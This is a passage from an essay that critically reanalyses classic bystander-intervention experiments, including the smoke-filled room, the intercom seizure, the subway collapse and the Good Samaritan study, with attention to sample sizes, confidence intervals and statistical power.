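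The other problem is that the students who reported the smoke were not certain of a fire either. At least one of them had also thought of steam, and he went to check anyway. Students who reported the smoke and students who didn't may have differed less in what they believed than in how sure they wanted to be before bothering somebody. A student who thinks there is a one in five chance of fire has good reason to mention it when he is alone. In front of two strangers who seem untroubled, he may want to be surer, because he fears seeming silly if it turns out to be steam. This is evaluation apprehension, and it differs from a game of chicken because he need not be hiding any terror of fire. Latané and Darley did not list it among the rival explanations, although it is close to the one Yudkowsky prefers.

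A different design could have separated these possibilities. If each student had had a silent button under the desk for calling the secretary, those who sincerely believed that the smoke was harmless would have left it alone, while those who were worried but embarrassed would have pressed it. The experimenters could also have asked the students to write down privately, in the second minute, how likely they thought a fire was. Without such a measure, the experiment shows that the presence of others kept people in their seats, but not how. The interviews suggest a change in belief, though the students' own accounts are not proof. Some of the behaviour also suggests it, since people who think that a building is on fire do not usually open a window and carry on with a form.

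### The limits of the experiment

All the participants were men from one university. This matters most for the idea that they were hiding fear, because Latané and Darley connected that idea with what people expected of male undergraduates. Women in 1968 might have behaved differently. Kinateder and Warren tested women and men and found no reliable difference between them, which offers some reassurance about the general pattern but doesn't show how women would have behaved in 1968.

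The students were also strangers who hardly spoke, and a remark such as "Does that look like smoke to you?" could have changed what happened in a group of three. Nida writes that this kind of influence is strongest when bystanders do not communicate, and that simply talking can eliminate the bystander effect. The smoke experiment did not test this, because Latané and Darley did not compare groups that talked with groups that kept quiet, and they told their confederates to shut down any conversation. The result describes people who can see one another but say almost nothing, which is a narrower situation than simply being with other people.

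Some students correctly concluded that the smoke was part of an experiment. Latané and Darley didn't report how many, so it is unclear how much of the effect they account for. It could be a fair amount, because being with others probably encouraged the suspicion. A student alone with a smoking vent has little reason to think it was staged, but if two other people are calmly filling in forms while their eyes water, a psychology experiment starts to seem the most likely explanation. The smoke was also ambiguous in other ways, and the effect often shrank or vanished when later experimenters staged unmistakable emergencies.

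Finally, the students only had to walk into a corridor and tell a member of staff, who would take over. They did not have to put out a fire, judge how serious it was or persuade anyone to leave the building. This makes it more striking that so many stayed in their seats. But having staff nearby may also have made it easier to stay, since a student could assume that the people who ran the building knew about the ventilation. Latané and Darley did not test what students would do if there was nobody in the corridor to tell.

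## The intercom seizure experiment and shared responsibility

The students in the smoke-filled room could see one another, which left several possible explanations for why they stayed in their seats. In their other experiment that year, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put each participant in a separate room, where they couldn't see the others' faces. They wanted to recreate what they understood to be the position of Kitty Genovese's neighbours.

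### An emergency over the intercom

The participants were 72 psychology students at New York University, 59 women and 13 men. An assistant took each student to a small room off a corridor and provided headphones with a microphone. Over the intercom, the experimenter explained that the students would discuss the personal problems of college life. He said that separate rooms would keep everyone anonymous and that he would not listen in. The separate rooms actually hid the fact that all the other voices were recordings. The experimenter claimed not to be listening so that students would not expect him to deal with an emergency.

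A switching device gave each speaker about two minutes and kept every other microphone off. The first speaker, a young man, said he was finding it hard to adjust to New York and added, with obvious embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures, particularly when studying hard or taking exams. Any other recorded voices followed, and the real student spoke last. On his second turn the young man began calmly, then grew louder and less coherent. He begged for help, stammered that he was going to die, choked and went quiet. People who judged the tape thought he had clearly broken down about 70 seconds into this turn. At 125 seconds the sound cut out, as if the switch had moved on to the next speaker.

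Darley and Latané varied whether the student believed that zero, one or four other people were listening. They timed her from the start of the seizure until she left her room. Every student who came out went straight to the assistant at the end of the hall. If a student had not come out after six minutes, they ended the trial.

The student knew that only the victim's microphone was on, so she couldn't ask the others what they thought or find out what they were doing. Their calm couldn't mislead her and they couldn't see her hesitate, but she knew that they could help. Darley and Latané thought this might hold her back in three ways, which the experiment can't separate. She shared the duty to help with the others, she would share the blame if nobody helped, and she could tell herself that somebody had already gone. Psychologists tend to call all three diffusion of responsibility, though the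 third is a guess about the facts, and if it is right, it is a good reason to stay put.

Students still had some fear of embarrassment even though each sat alone. Darley and Latané say that they worried about overreacting, ruining the experiment and breaking the promised anonymity. But a student who thought she was the only listener had the same worries, so these worries cannot easily explain why extra listeners made a difference.

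### What the students did

| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students tested | Reported before the sound cut out | 95% confidence interval | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 11 (85%) | 55% to 98% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 16 (62%) | 41% to 80% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 4 (31%) | 9% to 61% | 166 seconds |

The intervals are exact, as for the smoke experiment. The average times apparently include students who never reported the seizure, counted as if they had taken all the time available, so the averages mix slow reporting with failure to report.

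Every student who thought she was the only listener eventually reported the seizure, compared with eight of the 13 (62%) who believed four others were listening. A longer trial would probably have produced few more reports, because nobody who had waited three minutes after the seizure went on to report it.

Differences as large as those in the table would arise by chance less than one time in 50. When Darley and Latané compared how quickly students responded, those with four other listeners were reliably slower than everyone else, but a single extra listener made no reliable difference.

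The students who stayed in their rooms did not seem indifferent. When the experimenter came in to end the trial, many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they often asked whether the young man was all right. If anything, they seemed more upset than the students who had gone for help. Darley and Latané concluded that these students had never decided to ignore him, but were still torn between guilt at leaving him and fear of making fools of themselves. The researchers did not measure how upset the students were, and anyone would have reason to be shaken after hearing a man choke and then sitting through minutes of silence. Still, the students' apparent distress is hard to reconcile with the apathy that commentators had seen in the Genovese case.

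The seizure experiment also differs from the smoke experiment, where the students who stayed in the room said that there was no fire. In the seizure experiment, the microphones picked up remarks such as "My God, he's having a fit", and Darley and Latané excluded only two students for not believing the seizure was real. Some of the others may have had doubts. On a checklist afterwards, 20 of 65 students ticked "I thought it must be some sort of fake", and 26 ticked that they hadn't known exactly what was happening. But they filled it in after learning the truth, when students who had done nothing had good reason to remember being suspicious.

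### Personality and the kind of bystander

Darley and Latané also tested whether some kinds of people were quicker to help. The students completed scales of authoritarianism, Machiavellianism, anomie (roughly, a sense of social disconnection), need for approval and social responsibility, and gave details of their backgrounds. Of 16 measures, only the size of the community where a student grew up was related to speed, and students from larger places were somewhat slower. This may be a fluke, because even if none of the 16 had any real connection with speed and the tests were independent, at least one would have about a 56% chance of passing the usual 5% threshold.

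The number of listeners had a large effect on helping, and none of the traits measured had an effect of similar size. These results are often taken to show that character doesn't matter, but with only about 65 students, a modest link between personality and helping could easily have gone undetected.

In some of the trials with one other listener, Darley and Latané changed who that listener was. The students in these trials were women, and 62% of them reported the seizure before the sound cut out, whether the other voice was a man's or a woman's. In a third version, the voice was that of a premedical student who sometimes worked in the emergency wards at Bellevue Hospital. All the students in this version reported the seizure in time rather than leaving it to him, but there were only five of them, so this is very weak evidence. Schwartz and Clausen (1970), in *Responsibility, norms, and helping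 in an emergency*, repeated the experiment with 179 students and found that women responded more slowly when another bystander was medically competent.

The 13 men responded about as fast as women in the same situation. Darley and Latané suggested that this was because the students only had to report the emergency, which takes no strength or medical skill. But every man they tested believed that one other person was listening, so the decline from 85% for sole listeners to 31% for those who believed four others were listening was measured only in women. Schwartz and Clausen found that other bystanders slowed women's responses but not men's.

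### The victim's chance of getting help

All these percentages are individual likelihoods. To find the group likelihood by the time the sound cut out, we can imagine real groups made up of students who behaved like the ones tested. With two listeners, each has a 62% chance of reporting, and with five, each has a 31% chance:

1 − (1 − 0.62)^2 = 1 − 0.38^2 ≈ 0.86

1 − (1 − 0.31)^5 = 1 − 0.69^5 ≈ 0.84

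| Listeners | Individual likelihood | Group likelihood | Independence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Two | 62% | 86% | 98% |
| Five | 31% | 84% | over 99.9% |

The young man is about as likely to get help by the end of the fit with five listeners as with one. Each of the five is much less likely to act than a lone listener, but the extra listeners make up for it. He would have been safer with five if each had been as likely to act as a lone listener.

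The formula assumes that people decide separately, which is reasonable here because people in separate rooms with dead microphones cannot influence one another. The small sample is a bigger problem, and the near-perfect match between 84% and 85% is partly luck. If the true individual likelihood with four other listeners were 9%, the bottom of its interval, the group likelihood would be 38%. If it were 61%, the top of the interval, the group likelihood would be 99%.

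Help also comes later when more people are listening. Darley and Latané applied the same formula to different moments in the fit and found that the victim's chances of having got help were about the same with one listener as with two throughout. With five, his chances were considerably worse during the first minute. After 45 seconds, he had about a 50% chance of having got help from a single listener and no chance of having got it from five. After the first minute, his chances were high in all three cases.

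The two sets of figures agree because the sound cut out about a minute after the fit began. (The stated timings make it 55 seconds, but that can't be exactly right, because the five students paired with the premedical student all reported before the cutoff and yet took 60 seconds on average.) The group of five therefore catches up at roughly the time the table's figures were taken. Its chance of a report jumps from zero to 84% in perhaps fifteen seconds because just four students left their rooms in that time. If one of the 13 had left by the 45-second mark, the formula would have given the group a 33% chance at that point. There probably was an early delay, but the estimate of its exact size isn't reliable. How much the delay matters depends on the emergency, and half a minute is a long time for someone who can't breathe.

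A later experiment had a slightly less favourable result for the victim. *Group Cohesiveness, Social Norms, and Bystander Intervention* (Rutkowski, Gruder and Romer, 1983) describes how male students in separate rooms heard a maintenance worker crash to the floor and cry out about his ankle. Among students who had not got to know one another beforehand, 55% of those in groups of two left their rooms within two minutes, against 26% of those in groups of four. Unlike Schwartz and Clausen's result, this suggests that group size affects men too. By the same formula, the worker had about an 80% chance of help from two listeners and 70% from four. With around 30 students in each condition, the difference between those two chances of help could easily be due to chance.

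### Why the groups in the smoke did worse

The chance that at least one person responded apparently fell in the smoke experiment, from 75% for a student alone to 38% for a group of three, but stayed level in the seizure experiment.

The most likely reason is that the students in the smoke could see one another doing nothing. Each student who sat still gave the other two a reason to do the same, so when one failed to report the smoke, the others tended to fail too. In the separate rooms, a student who froze had no effect on the others, so one member of a group of five could still go for help while the other four hesitated.

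This comparison is not a controlled test, because the experiments differed in many other ways. Smoke from a vent might be steam, but a man who says he is dying is harder to explain away. The students were themselves at risk from the smoke but not from the seizure. The smoke participants were all men, while the seizure participants were mostly women. The smoke experiment also used real groups, whereas each student in the seizure experiment listened alone and any other bystanders were recorded voices.

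Stalder found better evidence by reanalyzing the studies that Latané and Nida had pooled in 1981. When bystanders were isolated from one another, the estimated chance that at least one would help averaged 89%, against 82% for a person alone. The original review had put the figure for a person alone at 84%, because of a small averaging error that Nida later confirmed, and had found no reliable difference. With the error corrected, victims were reliably more likely to get help from an isolated group than from a lone individual. Their chances also tended to rise as isolated groups grew.

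Victims fared worse when bystanders could see or talk to one another. In studies of real groups, a lone person helped 61% of the time on average, while at least one member helped in 51% of groups of two and 49% of groups of three. Adding more people made no consistent difference. Stalder cautions that the two kinds of study may have differed in ways other than what bystanders could see, and the figures for isolated groups all come from the formula. Even so, dozens of comparisons fit the pattern of the two 1968 experiments. Sharing responsibility makes each person less likely to act, but the victim is generally worse off than with a single bystander only when bystanders can also see each other doing nothing.

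### Whether responsibility was really the cause

One flaw in the seizure experiment is that larger groups had a longer gap between the young man mentioning his seizures and appearing to have one. Each speaker had about two minutes, so the gap was about two minutes for a student who thought she was the only listener. A student in the largest group heard four more speakers first, which made the gap about ten minutes. Some of the slower responses may have come from students who had half forgotten the warning.

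Korte (1970), in *Group Influences on the Helpfulness of Accident Witnesses*, avoided this problem by keeping the number of listeners the same. Sixty men at Harvard's summer school each heard over an intercom what sounded like the experimenter having a severe asthma attack, and each believed that two other participants could hear it too. Korte told half of the men that the other two were strapped into their seats for physiological recordings and so were not free to help. Fifteen of these 30 men went and found the experimenter, compared with 11 of the 30 who thought all three were free.

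The gap is in the predicted direction, but it is weak evidence. In Korte's own analysis, it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It looks weaker in a simple comparison of 15 in 30 with 11 in 30, where chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than 40% of the time. The clearest sign of diffusion of responsibility may be a note one man wrote during the attack. He suspected a trick, but reasoned that if the attack was real, "the other two can take care of him."

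Korte also varied what the men heard from the other two participants, and the result was the opposite of what he had predicted. When the others said nothing, 55% of the men found the experimenter. When the others casually remarked that he seemed all right, 40% did, and when they exclaimed that he was choking and in serious trouble, only 35% did. The drop was just as large among men who believed that the others were strapped down, which counts against the explanation that a man who hears somebody else raise the alarm expects that person to go. With only ten men in each combination of conditions, the drop could be due to chance.

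If the result is real, it casts some doubt on the idea that open alarm will get people to act. Yudkowsky's fire alarm works by making it socially acceptable to leave the building. Each person has to leave for himself, whereas one person can help a stranger on everyone's behalf. Someone who is holding back because others could help may need to know that nobody has done so yet, which he can't learn from an alarm.

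## Experiments with clearer and more dangerous emergencies

The students in the smoke-filled room could tell themselves that the smoke was steam. A scream is harder to explain as something harmless, and several experiments tested whether the presence of other people still discourages someone from acting when an emergency is more obvious or more dangerous.

### A fall behind a curtain

In *A Lady in Distress* (1969), Latané and Judith Rodin invited 120 male students at Columbia to what they described as a market research survey. A young woman handed out questionnaires and went into her office, separated from the students' room only by a folding curtain. A few minutes later, a tape played the sounds of her climbing onto a chair, then a crash and a scream. According to Time magazine, she moaned "Oh my God" and complained that she couldn't get something off her foot. A student counted as helping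 if he pulled back the curtain, went round by the corridor or just called out to ask if she was all right.

| Who was in the room | Number tested | Somebody helped | Independence baseline | Implied individual likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One student alone | 26 students | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Two friends | 20 pairs | 70% | 91% | 45% |
| Two strangers | 20 pairs | 40% | 91% | 23% |
| One student with a passive confederate | 14 students | 7% | 70% | 7% |

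The last column gives the chance of helping that each free participant would need to have, if people decided separately, to produce the observed rate. That chance falls steadily from participants who were alone to those sitting beside somebody who ignored the noise. The bottom figure comes from one student out of 14 helping, so the true rate could be as high as a third.

Time reported that only 20% of those with company helped. That figure probably counts individuals, since eight of the 40 students paired with strangers helped. Counted by pairs, the woman got help from eight out of 20, or 40%, which is still well below the 70% of students who helped when they were alone.

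Pairs of friends helped much more often than pairs of strangers, though still less often than two people would if they had no influence on each other. Latané and Rodin noticed that strangers glanced at each other furtively, while friends often talked about the noise and agreed on what to do. This fits the idea that silence between bystanders accounts for much of the drop in helping.

The bystander effect persisted even when students heard a cry of pain, but the emergency was not entirely clear. The students could not see the woman, and a hurt foot might have been only a sprain. Three in ten of the students who were alone did nothing, and many of those who failed to help said afterwards that they had not been sure what had happened or had thought it wasn't serious.

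People who didn't help have a motive to say they doubted the emergency was real. When Korte staged an asthma attack over an intercom, 12 of the 60 men later said they had been completely sceptical that it was real, and 11 of those 12 had failed to reach the victim. Only two men had voiced any doubt during the attack. Korte suspected that much of the scepticism was an excuse. To find out whether doubt stops people from helping, an experimenter has to vary how much doubt they have rather than ask them about it later.

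### The same accident with and without a cry

Russell Clark and Larry Word staged a clearer emergency in *Why Don't Bystanders Help? Because of Ambiguity?* (1972). Students filled in questionnaires alone, in pairs or in groups of five, and everyone in a group was a real participant. A maintenance man carrying a ladder and venetian blinds walked through the room. Soon afterwards the students heard a loud crash next door, and the man cried out in pain.

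Every student who was alone went to help, and so did somebody in every pair and every group of five. By contrast, in the previous four years of experiments, people had been less likely to act when others were present. These students did not know the man, but they went to help without waiting for somebody else to look worried, even though they could see one another, as in the smoke-filled room.

A 100% response rate for groups can hide a lot of hesitation, though. If each member of a group of five had only a 60% chance of going to help, at least one would still go 99% of the time. Response times are a more sensitive measure. Students who were with others were slightly slower to help, so company still had some influence, but the delays were too small to matter much to the injured man.

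Clark and Word then repeated the experiment without the cry. The man fell with the same crash but made no sound to suggest that he was hurt.

| Who heard the fall | Somebody helped, with the cry | Somebody helped, without the cry | Independence baseline, without the cry |
|---|---|---|---|
| One student | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Two students | 100% | 20% | 51% |
| Five students | 100% | 40% | 83% |

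The baselines assume that each student in a group decided separately and had the same 30% chance of helping as a lone student. That gives 51% for pairs (1 − 0.7^2) and about 83% for groups of five (1 − 0.7^5), and both kinds of group fell far short. If the students did decide separately, the results imply that each had about a 10% chance of helping in a pair or a group of five, a third of the chance for a student alone. So the bystander effect seemed to return when the noise could have been just a dropped ladder.

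This evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The percentages are all multiples of ten, so each condition may have had only about ten trials. If there were ten lone students and three helped, the true rate for a person alone could be as low as 7%. The baseline for five people would then be about 29%, and the observed 40% would show no inhibition. The experiment leaves little doubt that the cry mattered, but it gives a much less precise estimate of how much the presence of others inhibited people when there was no cry.

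In *Helping as a Function of Number of Bystanders and Ambiguity of Emergency*, Solomon, Solomon and Stone (1978) reported a similar pattern from one field study and three laboratory studies. Ambiguity reduced helping overall and made the number of bystanders matter more.

Without the cry, the share of lone students who helped in Clark and Word's experiment fell from 100% to 30%, although nobody was there to reassure or embarrass them. Much of the drop in helping therefore had nothing to do with the presence of other people. People who hear an unexplained crash often do nothing even when alone, so an observer who saw only the groups might blame social pressure for inaction that would mostly have happened anyway.

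### What a cry for help adds

The cry may not have worked just by showing that the man was hurt. In an experiment reported in *Helping behavior*, Yakimovich and Saltz tested 33 male students at Wayne State University, one at a time, in a second-floor room above a workman who was washing windows. The workman knocked over his ladder, screamed and lay on the ground clutching his ankle. Every student jumped up and went to the window, so all of them saw him.

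In one version the man moaned and swore softly, and five of 17 students (29%) helped. In the other he also called out "help" now and then, and 13 of 16 (81%) helped. Shouting down to ask whether he needed anything was enough to count as helping. Most of the students who heard no call for help looked at the man writhing in pain and went back to their questionnaires without speaking to him.

Yakimovich and Saltz had expected the call for help to make the injury seem worse. They showed both versions to eight graduate students. Five saw no difference in how much pain the man was in, and three thought he seemed in more pain when he did not call. Several volunteered that they would have helped the man who called because he had asked.

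This is a rough check, because there were only eight judges and they compared two performances, while each student saw only one. The students at the window almost certainly knew that something had happened, but they may have doubted whether the man needed them. A workman who swears at his ankle and doesn't ask for help might be about to get up. An appeal for help removes that excuse and also makes refusal more awkward, so its effect doesn't come only from the information it gives about the injury.

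This broadens the meaning of "ambiguous emergency", since a bystander can be certain that somebody is hurt and still believe that he doesn't have to do anything. The broader meaning also risks circularity. If researchers call an emergency clear whenever everybody helps and ambiguous whenever they don't, ambiguity will explain every result. Clark and Word avoided this by changing one feature of the same accident, and Yakimovich and Saltz by asking independent judges.

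### A collapse on the subway

The best-known early study of a visible emergency outside the laboratory is *Good Samaritanism* (1969), by Irving Piliavin, Judith Rodin and Jane Piliavin. Teams of students rode a New York express train on a stretch of about seven and a half minutes without stops. Shortly after the train left the station, one of them staggered forward, collapsed and lay looking at the ceiling. He carried a cane and appeared to be ill in 65 trials, and he smelled of alcohol and carried a bottle in a paper bag in another 38.

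Passengers helped the apparently ill man in 62 of the 65 trials (95%), usually within seconds, and the apparently drunk man in 19 of 38 (50%). Larger groups of passengers were no slower to respond, although the researchers had expected the slowing seen in the seizure experiment. More than one person helped in about 60% of the trials in which passengers helped. People who can see one another can copy action as well as inaction, though a second helper may also come forward because a grown man is hard to lift alone.

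The study didn't compare people in company with people alone, so it doesn't refute the bystander effect, though it is sometimes treated as if it did. Its 95% figure is the chance that at least one passenger helped. On average, between eight and nine passengers were in the part of the carriage where the man fell. If they decided separately, each would need only about a 30% chance of helping to produce that figure. A lone passenger might have helped nearly every time, so the results are compatible with a large bystander effect. The study does show that a man who collapses in front of a carriage full of strangers, and doesn't look drunk, will probably get help.

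Piliavin and colleagues explained the difference between the two victims by arguing that seeing someone collapse is upsetting, and that people try to end that feeling in whichever way has the fewest drawbacks for them. Helping a drunk may be unpleasant or even risky, and few people will blame a passenger who leaves him alone. Ignoring a sick man with a cane is harder to justify to other people or to oneself. But doubt about whether the drunk needs help could also account for some of the difference, since he may only need to sleep it off.

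### A slight attacker and a menacing one

In the experiments described so far, the helper was in little danger. *The unresponsive bystander* (Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues, 2006) tested whether company still inhibits people from helping when someone is being violent. *The bystander phenomenon revisited* (Jarrett, 2005) describes the procedure. The researchers told 86 participants that they would observe how men and women flirt, over a live video link from the next room, but the footage was a recording. Two couples met without incident. In the third clip, two actors played a meeting in which the man grew steadily more aggressive until he was abusive and violent towards the woman.

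Some participants saw a slight man and others a very large one. Half watched alone. The rest sat with a confederate, who shrugged when the trouble started and said he or she did not want to get involved.

| Attacker | Went to help when alone | Went to help beside the passive confederate |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 50% | 6% |
| Large and menacing | 44% | 40% |

Fischer and colleagues concluded that the usual bystander effect does not occur in more dangerous emergencies, but their sample was too small for so firm a conclusion. The 86 participants were spread over four conditions, with only about 21 in each. With groups that small, the true drop in helping could easily be 20 or 30 percentage points, even though the observed drop was four. The important comparison is between that drop and the 44-point drop in the less dangerous emergency. On a rough calculation with equal groups, chance alone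 would produce a difference that large about 4% of the time, just under the usual 5% threshold. The 2011 review that pooled bystander research also found a weaker effect in dangerous emergencies, so the evidence for a weaker effect doesn't come from this experiment alone.

Participants who watched alone were no more likely to help when the attacker was large. The greater danger to the woman may have encouraged them to help, while the greater danger to themselves discouraged them. Among participants who had company, the rate of helping rose from 6% to 40% when the attacker was large.

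The confederate's remark also makes the 6% hard to interpret. If anything, "I don't want to get involved" implies that there is something to get involved in. Hearing it may have made staying put seem acceptable, whereas the calm faces in the smoke-filled room could make the smoke seem harmless.

### Doubt and the cost of doing nothing

Fischer and colleagues gave two reasons why danger should weaken the bystander effect. People recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, so they have less need to look at others to find out what is happening. Refusing to help also brings more guilt, blame or distress when the victim may be badly hurt, so people will accept worse consequences for themselves in order to help.

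A simplified calculation shows why these are hard to tell apart. Suppose that a bystander thinks there is a probability q that the emergency is real. Doing nothing in a real emergency would cost L, helping costs C in effort or risk, and a false alarm in front of other people costs E in embarrassment. The bystander helps when:

q × L > C + (1 − q) × E

E is zero for someone who is alone. If L is 10, C is 1 and E is 4, a lone bystander helps when q is above 10%, but one with an audience helps only when q is above about 36%. Anyone whose estimate falls between those figures would help if alone but not if others were present. Certainty removes this difference, because there is no risk of a false alarm when q is 100%. Higher stakes reduce it. If L is 100, the thresholds fall to 1% and about 5%, so a bystander who thinks there is a 20% chance of a real emergency will help in either situation, despite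 being no more certain than before.

None of these experiments cleanly separates the two reasons. Clark and Word came closest to isolating doubt, since the fall was the same in both versions, but a man who cries out also sounds more badly hurt than one who doesn't. A larger attacker makes the danger clearer, but he also threatens the woman with worse injury and makes stepping in riskier. Yakimovich and Saltz kept the apparent pain roughly constant but tested every participant alone.

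A third possible reason is that another bystander can be useful in a fight. Peter Fischer and Tobias Greitemeyer tested this in *The Positive Bystander Effect* (2013) by staging a bicycle theft. When the thief looked fierce, people were more willing to step in if another bystander was present than if they were alone. A fierce thief does not make the bicycle more valuable, so greater harm from doing nothing is an unlikely explanation. The wish for backup is a better one, though it is less convincing for the 2006 experiment, where the only potential ally had just refused to get involved.

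A better test would vary doubt and stakes separately. Some participants could watch an accident in full view that was either plainly minor or plainly grave. Others could hear the same muffled crash from the next room after seeing a worker carry in either cardboard boxes or large sheets of glass. If doubt matters more, the presence of others should make little difference to people who saw the accident, even a minor one, but should inhibit people who heard the crash, whatever the worker was carrying. If the harm that could come from doing nothing matters more, the presence of others should inhibit people less when the worker was carrying glass, even though nobody knows whether he is hurt.

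The answer matters for Yudkowsky's argument, which concerns an extreme danger whose signs he expects to stay arguable. The experiments support him in that company inhibits people most when they can read an event as harmless or as requiring nothing of them. If doubt is the main cause of inhibition, the size of the danger from AGI will do little to make people act while they can still explain away its signs. But if high stakes weaken inhibition even among people who are unsure, someone who sees a modest chance of catastrophe may be less inhibited than a student who smells something odd in a waiting room. In either case, it is a problem for the argument that seven in ten of Clark and Word's lone students ignored the crash, since nobody else was there to inhibit them.

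## The Good Samaritan experiment on time pressure

People sometimes do nothing even when they are alone, as many of Clark and Word's lone students did. One ordinary reason is being busy. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, tested this by sending trainee ministers, some of them in a hurry, past a man slumped in a doorway. Each student walked alone and the experimenters placed no other bystanders on the route, so the experiment can show people failing to act but not a bystander effect.

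### The walk between two buildings

Darley and Batson took their idea from the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite, a temple assistant, pass by a man whom robbers have left half dead, and a Samaritan, a religious outcast, stops to help him. They imagined the priest and the Levite as busy public men "glancing furtively at their sundials". They predicted that people in a hurry would help less, and that thinking about religion would not make people help more.

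Sixty-seven students at Princeton Theological Seminary filled in questionnaires about their religious beliefs. The researchers could reach 47 of them by telephone and tested those 47 over three days in December 1970. They left out four who had become suspicious and three whose sessions had gone wrong, so the results cover 40 students.

Each student read a short passage and prepared to give a three-to-five-minute talk on it without notes. Nineteen students read the parable itself, and the other 21 read about jobs that seminary graduates might do well. An assistant then explained that space was tight and drew a map to an office in the next building, where the student would record the talk. He told some students that it would be a few minutes before anyone was ready for them, and others that everything was ready and they should go straight over. He looked at his watch and told the rest that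 they were late and had better hurry.

The route led through an alley, where a man sat slumped in a doorway with his head down and his eyes closed. The man coughed twice and groaned as the student went by. If the student stopped, the man said he had a respiratory condition, had just taken a pill and only needed to rest. Darley and Batson wanted it to be unclear whether he was ill, drunk or even dangerous.

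The man in the doorway scored each student's response without knowing how much of a hurry the student was in or what the talk was about:

- 0: did not notice that he might need help
- 1: noticed that he might need help but offered none
- 2: did not stop but helped indirectly, for example by telling someone in the next building
- 3: stopped and asked whether he needed help
- 4: insisted on taking him indoors, then left him
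- 5: refused to leave him, or insisted on taking him somewhere else, such as the infirmary or out for coffee

The researchers counted a score of 2 or more as helping. They had added the top score after some students in a trial run were hard to get rid of. In the experiment itself, the man sometimes had to ask a student like this several times to leave, and he grew panicky that the next student would arrive.

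### How much difference hurry made

| Hurry | Students | Helped | 95% confidence interval | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 5 (63%) | 24% to 91% | 3.0 |
| Intermediate | 22 | 10 (45%) | 24% to 68% | 1.8 |
| High | 10 | 1 (10%) | 0.3% to 45% | 0.7 |

Darley and Batson did not report the number of students at each level of hurry, but only one set of group sizes fits the percentages and averages they did report. The intermediate-hurry group is large because they made a mistake in the random assignment.

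The percentages are famous, and readers rarely see how few students they describe. The 63% is five students out of eight, and the 10% is one out of ten. The overall pattern did pass the usual test of significance, both for whether students helped and for how much. Fisher's exact test gives a similar answer when it compares the ten students in a great hurry with the other 30, half of whom helped. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that improbable about 3% of the time. But if just one more of the ten had helped, that figure would have been about 14%. It is very plausible that hurry makes people less likely to stop, and the experiment is decent evidence for it, but nobody should treat a drop from 63% to 10% as a measurement of how much less likely. (The chart in JoVE's teaching video about the study replots the 1973 averages, so it isn't a replication.)

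Many people seem reluctant to believe that something as trivial as being in a hurry could affect whether someone helps. Pietromonaco and Nisbett (1982), in *Swimming upstream against the fundamental attribution error*, told people that hurry had affected helping and that personality measures had failed to predict it, then asked them to make their own predictions. The "error" in the title is the habit of explaining what people do by their character and overlooking their situation. According to the paper's subtitle, participants made "weak generalizations" from what they had learned.

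Hurry does not fully explain the students' inaction, either. Three of the eight students with time to spare and 12 of the 22 in the intermediate-hurry group did nothing for the man.

### Failing to take it in, or choosing to go on

Darley and Batson did not think the hurried students were callous, and they offered two explanations. The first is that hurry narrows what people take in. When interviewed afterwards, almost all the hurried students mentioned that the man, on reflection, might have needed help, but many apparently had not realised this while they were near him. In terms of the five-step model, they noticed the man but failed to interpret the event as an emergency, so they did not see that they had a moral decision to make.

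Other students seemed anxious after leaving the alley, as if they had understood the situation and decided to keep going. Darley and Batson's second explanation is that these students were torn between the man in the doorway, who might need help, and the experimenter, who had asked for their help and was relying on them to arrive. People in a hurry often face this conflict, because somebody is usually waiting for them.

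The scores suggest that both explanations are right about some of the students. The ten students in a great hurry scored seven points in total. Given the averages for each topic, between four and six of the nine who didn't help must have scored 0, which meant they hadn't realized the man might need help. The other three to five had realized this but offered none. This split is less reliable than it looks, because the researchers sometimes had to use a questionnaire after the event to tell a 0 from a 1, and students who had walked past a groaning man had a motive not to remember thinking he was ill.

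The philosopher John Doris, in *Moral Character, Moral Behavior*, doubts that a sense of duty to the experimenter could have influenced the students much. They were volunteers, received $2.50 in all, and had only just met the experimenter. Doris also argues that a man slumped in a doorway was a rare enough sight in Princeton in 1970 to suggest that something was badly wrong.

This is a good argument against thinking that the students had carefully compared the two duties and found punctuality more important, but a weaker one against thinking that they felt torn. Someone had just told them they were late, and that demand was definite, whereas the man's need was only a possibility. A person can give way to a small, certain obligation and regret it a minute later. Darley and Batson report that these students appeared anxious, which fits this explanation, but they give no measurement.

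Neither explanation involves other bystanders. A student in the alley could have worried about embarrassing himself in front of the man, but there was no other bystander whose reaction he could copy or who could help instead.

### Whether the parable made a difference

The experiment is popular partly because Darley and Batson report that, on several occasions, a student on his way to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over the victim. Only four of the 40 students were both in a great hurry and due to speak on the parable, so this can't have happened many times unless some of the less hurried students did it too.

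Of the students preparing to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, 53% helped, compared with 29% of those preparing to talk about careers. Their average helping scores were 2.3 and 1.3. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Darley and Batson concluded that "thinking about the Good Samaritan did not increase helping behavior".

That conclusion doesn't follow. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald challenged it in a 1975 reanalysis, and *Good Samaritans in experiments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the problem. Ten of the 19 students who had read the parable helped, compared with six of the 21 who hadn't, so those who had read it were about 1.8 times as likely to help. A non-significant result means that chance could fairly easily have produced the difference, not that the true difference is zero, and the distinction matters with so few students. The figures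 are compatible with anything from the parable lowering the rate of helping by about 6 percentage points to its raising it by almost 50.

The experiment was unlikely to detect even a large effect. If the parable raised the rate of helping from 29% to 53%, an experiment with 40 students would find a significant difference only about a third of the time. Darley and Batson would have needed about 130 students to have a four in five chance of finding one.

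They made this mistake more easily because they had predicted that religious thoughts would not increase helping. When they failed to find a difference, they wrote that the hypothesis was confirmed, but an underpowered experiment will seem to confirm nearly any prediction of no effect. Elsewhere in the paper they are more careful, acknowledging that the results leaned towards the parable having an effect and saying that reminders of the duty to help mattered less than many people, themselves included, would have expected.

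The LessWrong post goes too far the other way by concluding that preparing a talk on the parable does make people more likely to help. When a commenter objected that ten out of 19 people helping, against six out of 21, was only suggestive, the post's author replied that the idea was already likely and the data made it more so. That is reasonable, but the data don't add much. Even assuming the effect size that fits them best, the data are only about 3.4 times as likely as they would be if the topic made no difference.

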